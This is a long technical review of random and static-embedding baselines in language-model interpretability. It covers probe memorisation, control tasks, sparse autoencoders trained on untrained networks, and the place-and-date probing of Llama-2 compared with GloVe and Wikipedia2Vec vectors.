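The first term is the correct answer. The second is noise with a standard deviation of about √(n/d), because each cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 500 words and 4,096 dimensions, the noise's standard deviation is 0.35, and the probe gets about 499 of the 500 words right. For a word outside the training list, only the noise term remains, so the probe is right half the time.

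In ordinary text, most test words are not new. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector of *walk* to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. Such a probe is wrong about "a long walk", but it is right most of the time. If *s* is the share of test tokens whose words occurred in training, *a* is how often the usual tag is correct for them, and *g* is how often a guess is correct for other words, then

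$$\text{accuracy}=s\,a+(1-s)\,g$$

Suppose 97% of test tokens are words that occur in the training data, their usual tag is correct 92% of the time, and guesses for the other words are correct 20% of the time. The probe then scores about 90%. If the researcher splits the data so that no test word occurs in training, the share of familiar tokens, *s*, is zero and the score falls to 20%.

### Untrained encoders and the amount of training data

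Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from this kind of memory. They used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. They trained some on language modelling, translation and two other tasks, and left others with their random initial weights. They then trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict tags from single hidden states, using 1%, 10% or all of the tagged sentences. The tags came from a set of either 45 parts of speech or 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with those around it.

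| Input to the classifier | Parts of speech, all data | 10% | 1% | Supertags, all data | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (each word's most frequent tag) | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Random word vectors | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 59.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Language model in both directions, first layer | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

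Random word vectors score about as well as giving each word its most frequent tag, as expected if the classifier memorises a tag for each word. With plenty of training data, the untrained LSTM scores higher than the random vectors because its hidden states also carry traces of neighbouring words, so the classifier can memorise combinations of words. With 1% of the data, few combinations recur. On parts of speech, the untrained LSTM then scores lower than the random vectors it takes as input, probably because the traces of other words act as noise. The gap between the untrained LSTM and the language model grows from 3 points to 20.

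Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a hidden state, choosing from about 1,000 words. The untrained LSTMs beat all the trained ones. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore does not come from a better record of nearby words.

Training did not always help. With all the data, LSTMs trained to reproduce their input sentence reached at most 93.1% on parts of speech, less than the untrained network. Parts of speech were easier to read from the first layer than from the second in most of the trained networks, and also in the untrained one (93.7% against 90.5%). This weakens a common type of claim about layers, because the architecture alone can produce such a difference.

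### What control tasks add

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give each word a fixed random tag, which makes it possible to detect memorisation without changing the amount of data. A probe can do no better than chance on words that were not in its training data, so its maximum accuracy is the share of test tokens whose words appeared in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

The method can distinguish representations that give similar probe accuracy. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained recurrent network and compared the output with ELMo's own layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored almost the same on both, with 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. On the random tags, the same kind of probe scored 75.7% with the untrained network and 65.2% with the second layer. Word identity is therefore harder to read from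 the second layer, which suggests that the part-of-speech accuracy there depends more on what the layer learned in training.

The gap was wider on a task about relations between words. For each word, the probe had to find the word it depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. A simple probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. In the control version, each word follows the same rule every time it occurs, attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer and default settings scored 93.0% on this meaningless task and 92.3% on the real one.

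Much of the problem is the probe's size. A linear probe for 45 tags on ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors has about 46,000 adjustable numbers, and a probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to a few dozen units at most, accuracy on parts of speech stayed at 97.2%, while selectivity, the gap between that accuracy and accuracy on the random tags, rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly disables parts of the probe during training, did not help.

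Control tasks have drawn two main objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they are unlike language: *love* can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, so the best solution is to memorise the tags. The other objection is that control accuracy depends on more than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The difference between ELMo's layers suggests that selectivity depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can read word identity from the vectors.

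*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that has to memorise every word needs many bits even if it ends up accurate.

### Random encoders over trained word vectors

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) uses trained GloVe word vectors and randomizes only the network that combines them into a sentence vector. Comparing this hybrid baseline with a trained encoder shows what training the encoder adds to trained word vectors. Because the word vectors are trained, the baseline's scores are not evidence of what random word vectors can do.

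The researchers tried three encoders and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. The first encoder multiplies each 300-dimensional word vector by a random matrix to produce 4,096 numbers, then takes the average or the maximum over the words. The second is an untrained LSTM. The third is an echo state network, a random recurrent network in which the influence of earlier words fades.

Across ten standard tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. The comparison with InferSent is fairer because both encoders used GloVe vectors, while SkipThought used older ones.

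The number of dimensions also affects scores. On a task that sorts questions by type, the plain 300-dimensional average of GloVe vectors scored 81.5%, the random projection 88.8% and InferSent 90.8%. So most of InferSent's lead over the plain average disappears when the baseline has as many dimensions as InferSent. Wieting and Kiela recommend a random projection of equal size as the standard comparison.

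Training the encoder helped on only some of the probes for specific properties. The random projection was best at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, with 97.1% accuracy, against 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. It was at chance (49.8%) at detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, because it ignores word order. The echo state network, which is also untrained, reached 62.9% on that task, above InferSent's 57.3% but below SkipThought's 69.4%. An untrained network can thus preserve some word order, so detecting word order in a model is not enough to show that training put it there.

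### Random word vectors as training data grows

Kocmi and Bojar (2017), in *An Exploration of Word Embedding Initialization in Deep-Learning Tasks*, found that networks could learn language tasks reasonably well even when their word vectors were random and fixed. They suggested that the later layers use such vectors as an index of words. Arora and colleagues studied how the amount of training data affects performance with fixed vectors. They trained a recurrent or convolutional network on top of fixed BERT, GloVe or random vectors, using between 1/256 of the data and all of it. The last two columns show the smallest tested share of the data with which a network using BERT still beat networks using the other vectors and all of the data.

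| Task | BERT | GloVe | Random | Share needed to beat GloVe | Share needed to beat random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | 94.8 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Positive and negative phrases (MPQA) | 89.6 | 88.7 | 84.9 | all | 1/16 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 91.6 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 1/64 | 1/256 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 78.8 | 66.8 | 61.7 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 51.7 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 1/256 | 1/64 |

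The CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, so a score of zero is chance level. Random vectors did better than GloVe on this task, which suggests that knowing which words are similar helps little in judging grammar. On most tasks, the scores of random and GloVe vectors rose quickly with more data, and the gap to BERT narrowed. The paper also mentions production systems at a large technology company where both kinds of vector matched or slightly beat contextual vectors, but it gives no figures.

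A simplified model shows why data can replace pretraining. Suppose each word has a true value, such as how positive it is, and the network sees *m* noisy measurements of it. With random vectors, one word's measurements tell the network almost nothing about another's. If the true values have variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², the best estimate is then approximately

$$\hat y=\frac{m}{m+\sigma^2}\;\bar y$$

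where ȳ is the average of the measurements. With σ² = 1, the estimate is half the average after one measurement and 95% of it after 19. Pretrained vectors help when *m* is small, because the network can use measurements of *delightful* to estimate *charming*. As *m* grows, both estimates approach the same value. The model assumes that the network has seen every word *m* times, so it does not cover new words.

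To find out which kinds of text benefit most from contextual embeddings, Arora and colleagues split the test items of seven tasks in half by each of three properties: complexity (long names, or long distances between grammatically linked words), ambiguity (words that had several labels in training) and the share of rare or unseen words. In 19 of 21 comparisons, BERT's lead over random vectors was larger in the half with more of the property. For names in news text, the lead was 7.7 points larger in the more ambiguous half.

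In the same comparison with GloVe, BERT's lead was larger on complex or ambiguous text in 11 of 14 comparisons, but larger on text with more unseen words in only 2 of 7. GloVe already has useful vectors for words missing from the labelled data. So BERT's extra lead over random vectors on unseen words comes mostly from knowledge of words, which static vectors also provide, while its extra lead on ambiguous text requires context.

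### Recent tests of language models

The part-of-speech test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the comparison with a larger set of untrained networks. It trained and tested probes on 500 sentences, using BERT and 100 copies of BERT with random weights. BERT's scores generally seemed high compared with always choosing the most common tag. Only its middle layers scored significantly better than the random copies, and the differences were much smaller. The paper notes that the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the token vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

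The gap is far larger when the test rules out memorisation. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia models from random initial weights to the end of training. They tested whether a linear probe could use a hidden state to tell if the subject of a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural. The probe's training and test phrases had no nouns in common. Probes on random numbers and on the prompt's tokens stayed near chance throughout. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe on the hidden states was almost perfect after 512 of 143,000 training steps.

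The same study decoded 35 WordNet categories, such as animals, from the output vectors of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The median accuracy was 0.50, or chance, before the model was trained and 0.874 afterwards. However, *dog* and *Dog* are separate tokens, and 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant in the probe's training data. When the researchers kept all variants of a word together in either the training set or the test set, the final median fell to 0.841. Accuracy for one category, nouns for relations, dropped to chance at every stage of the model's training, so its earlier above-chance accuracy had come entirely from these variants.

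A random baseline would not have revealed this leak. In the untrained model, *dog* and *Dog* have unrelated vectors because only training makes the variants similar, so accuracy is at chance with either split. Random vectors reveal leakage when exactly the same item recurs, but not when near-copies do.

Probes can also rely on features other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. On average, the real probes beat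 this control by 0.28 in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and by 0.26 in a slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 model, so they detect more than position.

### A low bar for claims about meaning

When a probe is tested on words it was not trained on and the split is sound, random vectors score at chance, so almost any vectors in which related words resemble each other will beat them. Pythia's rise from 0.50 to 0.841 on WordNet categories shows that training organised its output vectors. But Nava and Wyart found that vectors computed from Wikipedia word counts also reflect WordNet's hierarchy, so the rise does not show that Pythia learned anything beyond word association. High selectivity does not show this either, because a linear probe on 300-dimensional static vectors could also be selective, as it would have too few weights to memorise random tags for tens of thousands of words.

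Simple baselines that use the text can score far above chance. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified which capabilities a user's request called for with 94% accuracy, while a classifier that only counted the request's words reached 83%. Stronger evidence that the probes used more than word counts came from 220 requests with misleading wording, on which the probes scored 60% and the classifier 39%.

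Even when a probe clearly beats text baselines, a simpler explanation can remain possible. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe on hidden states to predict when a model would be sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier on weighted word counts. However, a predictor based only on the model's uncertainty scored 0.727 against the probe's 0.760, and this difference was not statistically significant with 135 families of problems.

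## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Unlike a probe, which tests for a property that a researcher chose in advance, an SAE needs no labels. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for, often with the help of another language model. Many features from trained networks get convincing descriptions, but so do many from networks with random weights.

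### How an autoencoder finds features and how a model scores them

The encoder of an SAE turns a hidden state *x* into a list of feature activations *h*, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of *x*:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_D\,h+b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a row in W_E, which determines when it fires, and a column in W_D, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises

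$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i h_i$$

The second term penalizes activation, so most features stay at zero. A common variant, TopK, drops this term and keeps only the *k* largest activations. Neither training objective measures whether features are meaningful. Researchers usually report the explained variance, the share of variation in the hidden states that the SAE reproduces.

Automated interpretability assigns meanings to features after the autoencoder is trained. A language model writes a short description of a feature based on passages in which it fires strongly. A model then uses only this description to predict where the feature fires. In detection, it picks out the passages that contain a token on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones on which the feature fires. The predictions are usually scored by AUROC, where 0.5 means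 that the description did not help.

### Similar scores from trained and random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
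| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random, likewise |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | random, likewise | trained |
| Control | trained | new random numbers at every occurrence |

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of them. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random networks also resembled the trained one more than the control on most reconstruction measures. At the smallest model sizes, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

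All the control's layers are trained, but *cat* gets a new vector every time it occurs, so the vector doesn't identify the word. The random networks give *cat* the same starting vector everywhere, although they have no learned layers. A high score therefore seems to depend mostly on word identity, which even a random embedding provides.

The sampled features fit this reading. In the step-0 network, one feature fired on *trainers*, whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. In a re-randomised network, another fired on the token *lat* in *latimes*, *superlativeness* and *Dovlatov*. In layer 8 of the trained network, a feature fired on *Development* and *Authority* in passages about economic development agencies.

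To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens. If p_t is the share that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on *trainers* has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or 2.08. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it stayed low, and the features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained networks had features that fired on many tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Averaging the scores of 100 features hides this group, and entropy alone would not identify it, because the control's features also had high entropy but meaningless descriptions.

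### Why an untrained network has describable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, which can both be true. One is that the input is already a sparse combination of features, and random layers preserve this. Suppose a vector is a sum of a few feature directions d_i with strengths z_i. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

$$W\sum_i z_i\,d_i=\sum_i z_i\,(W d_i)$$

The features change direction but keep their strengths, so the same few are active and an SAE can learn the new directions as easily as the old ones.

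Token vectors allow the sparsest possible code, because each position at layer 0 holds exactly one of about 50,000 vectors. An SAE for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 features, enough to give every token several of its own. Transformer layers add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it, so some information about the token remains after many random layers.

The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues tested both explanations on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. SAEs encoded these data far more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Most of this difference disappeared after both datasets passed through a small random network, so the network's output was fairly easy to encode sparsely for either input.

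GloVe vectors were also easier to encode sparsely than Gaussian noise, though by a smaller margin than the artificial data. Passing either the GloVe vectors or the noise through a random network made them easier to encode. Static word vectors therefore have some of the structure that SAEs exploit, and the architecture adds more. The experiments do not show which source matters more in Pythia.

Researchers who replied in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...*, mostly accepted the results but attributed them to the scoring method. "Fires on this token" is the easiest kind of description to write and test, so a score that counts all features equally rewards it. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had run the comparison two years earlier. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with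 random weights and found many single-token features, such as *span*, *file* and *nature*. They could not make sense of most of the others, which fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

Trained models also have single-token features. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analyzed 3.5 million features from five models and found the single-token ones concentrated in layer 0. This agrees with the rising entropy in trained Pythia models, and it means a random baseline is most likely to match a trained network in the early layers.

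### Measures that separate trained from random networks

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) responded to Heap and colleagues with a comparison in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of both the finished Pythia-1B and its untrained step-0 version. Automated interpretability scores, this time measured by detection instead of fuzzing, were again only slightly higher for the trained model. Tests with labelled concepts separated the two models much more clearly.

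Sparse probing is the clearest of these tests. For a concept such as a person's profession or the language of a text, the researcher picks the features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a probe on only those features. SAEs from the trained model did much better than those from the random model, which scored about the same as, or worse than, probes on individual entries of the hidden state.

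However, a plain probe on the full hidden states, with no SAE, reached 84% accuracy on the random model and 94% on the trained one, so only the ten-point difference requires anything that Pythia learned. The test averages hidden states over all the tokens in a text, so a probe can again memorise which words go with each label.

Two other SAEBench tests gave opposite results. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused, say, profession with gender, and measures how much switching off the gender features helps. The trained model scored higher on this test. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one class harms only that class's probe, and the random model scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this second result, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

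*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a later audit by one of SAEBench's co-authors, suggests disregarding both results. It found that scores for targeted probe perturbation often fell as an SAE was trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. Sparse probing did better, with scores that generally rose the more closely an SAE's features matched the true ones. The evidence for a difference between trained and random Pythia therefore comes mainly from the probing results.

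Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They suggest that language is unusual because a rare concept often has a rare word of its own. A knight fork has no token of its own, so a feature that only recognises tokens cannot detect it.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead of the model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE. When an SAE scores as well on a random model as on a trained one, the score does not depend on what the model learned. Randomising the SAE instead tests whether the score depends on the SAE having found particular directions. It does not if a partly random SAE scores as well as a fully trained one on the same model. That result would not be evidence that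 the model had learned little, because its hidden states could be full of learned concepts that many different dictionaries pick up.

The researchers began with artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each data point was made from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, and counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a high cosine with it. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features at a cosine above 0.8. For comparison, the best match among 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.35.

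When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true in language models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features that generated the data.

There is no list of true features for real hidden states, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three restricted ones, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first had a frozen random decoder. The second could adjust its decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had frozen random encoder weights and learned only its thresholds and decoder. They tested the SAEs on sparse probing and on editing, for example by changing the features for *Paris* so that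 the model places it in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
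| Frozen random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary states that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline achieves all three. The one that nearly matches trained SAEs on probing is far behind them on editing. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, fully trained SAEs significantly outperformed the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

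The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, the score for an edit that did nothing, because they average how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. One restricted SAE on Llama 3 8B had zero explained variance and chance-level probing results, yet scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE in that comparison scored 0.527. On Gemma's layer 12, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect, while 0.73 is a real match.

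A baseline with a frozen decoder is only partly random, because its encoder is still trained. The encoder alone determines when a feature fires, and interpretability and probing scores depend only on that, so this baseline is a poor test of either. Freezing the encoder is a better test, and it lowered probing scores by 8 points with one feature and 12 with five. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had an interpretability score above 0.7.

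The decoder that stays near its starting point has more freedom than "near" suggests. A direction *v* with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start *r* can be written as

$$v=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where *u* is any direction perpendicular to *r*. If training turns *u* towards a concept, *v* can have a cosine of 0.6 with that concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this is about 29 standard deviations above what a random direction would have. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of landing within a cosine of 0.8 of a given concept, but this does not rule out partial alignment, which may be enough to edit the concept. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the possible cosine is still 0.31. The editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

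The baselines show that a good score is not enough to identify a model's own features. Further evidence comes from Paulo and Belrose, cited by Chanin, who found that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start. An SAE feature can be a useful detector of a concept without being a unit the model itself uses.

### Feature geometry compared with random directions

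In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features that fire in the same texts also point in similar directions. They took an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and recorded which features fired within the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents. They used only these records to divide the features into groups, which they call lobes. When they divided the features into two lobes, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose.

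They compared the lobes with the decoder directions in two ways, each with its own null:

| Test | What the null randomised | What it kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the lobes and clusters based on cosine similarity | which feature belongs to which cosine cluster | the lobes, and the number and sizes of the clusters |
| Accuracy of a probe that predicts a feature's lobe from its direction | all the directions, replaced by random ones of length 1 | the lobes, and the number of features and dimensions |

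The real features beat the first null by 954 standard deviations and the second by 74. These numbers don't measure the size of the effect, because with 16,000 features, scores vary very little from one shuffle to the next, and even modest agreement can be hundreds of standard deviations from chance. The results establish that firing together is related to pointing in similar directions.

Neither null preserves word co-occurrence. Features for *theorem* and *integral* would fire in the same documents, and static word vectors already place such words close together. An SAE trained on static vectors might therefore produce similar lobes, and a comparison with random directions can't rule this out. The second null also removes the uneven spread of the real directions, which shuffling the directions among the features would have preserved.

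Li and colleagues also compared the shape of the set of features with a Gaussian cloud that spreads equally in all directions. The features' variance fell steeply from one direction to the next, especially in the middle layers. This baseline preserves hardly any of the features' structure, so trained vectors of almost any kind would differ from it. They also measured how tightly the features cluster, using a Gaussian with the same covariance as the features for comparison. This second baseline has the same unequal variances, so the cloud's elongated shape alone does not explain the clustering they found, which was strongest in the middle layers.

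*The Geometry of Concepts* looked for parallelograms such as *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* among SAE features and at first found mostly noise. Clearer shapes appeared in Gemma's hidden states after linear discriminant analysis removed directions unrelated to the labelled relations, such as word length. Like a probe, this method can separate even random vectors when there are more dimensions than examples. A fair baseline would assign the same labels to random vectors and apply the same projection.

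## Decoding experiments with static vectors: places, dates, pain and emotion

Several prominent claims about maps, timelines and feelings inside language models appeared without a comparison with static word embeddings. Barenholtz added this comparison and found that static vectors reproduced much, but not all, of the decoding results.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn only "superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the real world. They concluded that their evidence favoured coherent representations, but claimed to have found only some of the basic ingredients of a world model.

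They compiled six lists of names with a known location or date. The last two columns of the table give the R² of their linear probes on the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

| Names | Number | Target | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
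| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For each name, they took the hidden state at the last token. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe that pays a penalty for large weights:

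$$\min_W\ \|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

Each row of A is the hidden state for one name, and each row of Y is its true location or date. The penalty λ limits how closely the probe can fit individual training names. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer scored hardly any higher, which suggests the information is available in linear form.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in this design, which is that the geography could come from the probe rather than the model. If a model had one feature for each country and no information about where the countries are, a probe could still learn each country's latitude from the training labels, attach it to that country's feature, and produce a good map.

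To check for this, they held out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had seen no places from the country. The probe tended to put the unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong position. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model itself contains the geography.

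Gurnee and Tegmark also knew that text alone carries geographic information. Louwerse and Zwaan showed this for real cities in 2009, and Louwerse and Benesh showed it for Middle-earth in 2012, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed word embeddings and small language models for the coordinates of cities and found only "limited" geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark discounted these results because the early studies covered a few hundred well-known cities with fairly weak correlations, and because the largest model in the 2021 study had 345 million parameters. They did not test static vectors on their own, much larger lists.

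### The same names with static vectors

Barenholtz did so for the worldwide places and the historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its static word vectors and kept the original split between training and test names. He also extracted hidden states from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, so he could score the static vectors and both models on the same names.

| Representation | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Year of death (R²) |
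|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, averaged input embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer compressed to 300 dimensions | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 |

FastText did slightly better than the other static vectors, with 0.59 on coordinates and 0.57 on year of death. Its set of names was slightly different because its vocabulary is larger. Averaged word vectors account for about half the variance in where places are and when people died.

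The language models have a large lead over static vectors, and most of it arises in the layers, as the model processes the name. Compressing the hidden states to 300 dimensions lowers Llama's scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the lead does not come from their size. Averaging Llama's input embeddings over the whole name gives about the same scores as static vectors, so joining the pieces of a name together does not explain the lead either.

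To see what a probe on static vectors could use, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name correlates with the place's coordinates. Names of eastern places tended to be closer to British spellings such as *learnt*, *organising* and *centred*. Names of western places tended to be closer to American universities and cities, such as *ucla*, *purdue* and *anaheim*, and names of southern places to words such as *dengue* and *madagascar*. The correlations reach 0.45. He selected the words with the most extreme correlations from almost 16,000, so the list illustrates the signal but is not a test of it.

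The signal is also spread widely over the vectors. When he removed the 20 dimensions that best capture country names, R² for latitude fell by 0.095, compared with 0.032 when he did the same for matched random words. Most of the score remained, so the probe does not depend on a few obviously geographic words.

MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, an announcement of the study's first version, still gives higher R² values for static vectors, from 0.71 to 0.87. The October 2026 version drops an analysis of 272 cities and reports the lower scores above.

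### How much of a map is knowing the country

A high R² on world coordinates requires less geography than it seems to. The variance of latitude over all places has two parts:

$$\text{total}=\text{variance between countries}+\text{variance within countries}$$

In these data, 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude lies between countries. A predictor that assigns every place the average coordinates of its country therefore scores 0.96 and 0.97. Barenholtz calls this predictor an oracle because he gives it each place's true country. It scores higher than Llama, even though it predicts the same coordinates for Marseille and Lille.

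Year of death is an even more extreme case. Dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, and the standard deviation over the whole list is roughly 16 times as large, so the century alone accounts for 99.6% of the variance. Ordering people perfectly within each century would barely change R².

Correlations within each country or century test whether the representations contain finer detail. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.35, compared with 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation exceeded 0.12. Within continents, Llama reached 0.80 and GloVe 0.33, but the country oracle reaches 0.92, so much of Llama's correlation there could come from information about the country alone.

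Another calculation supports the same reading. Barenholtz replaced each prediction from Llama's probe with the average prediction for all places in the same true country. This removed all variation within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The probe's distinctions between places in the same country therefore added more error than they removed, perhaps because some of its predictions fell in the wrong country.

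The language models' lead is still not trivial, because recognising the country of thousands of places from their names takes a lot of knowledge. But word associations also carry this kind of knowledge, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions. A probe can then supply the coordinates, as Gurnee and Tegmark feared.

### Vectors that identify the place or person

Wikipedia2Vec also learns static vectors for whole articles, called entity vectors, which avoid the ambiguity of averaging the word vectors in a name. Barenholtz compared entity vectors with the language models on 5,984 places and 4,707 people.

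| Representation | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error | Year of death (R²) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

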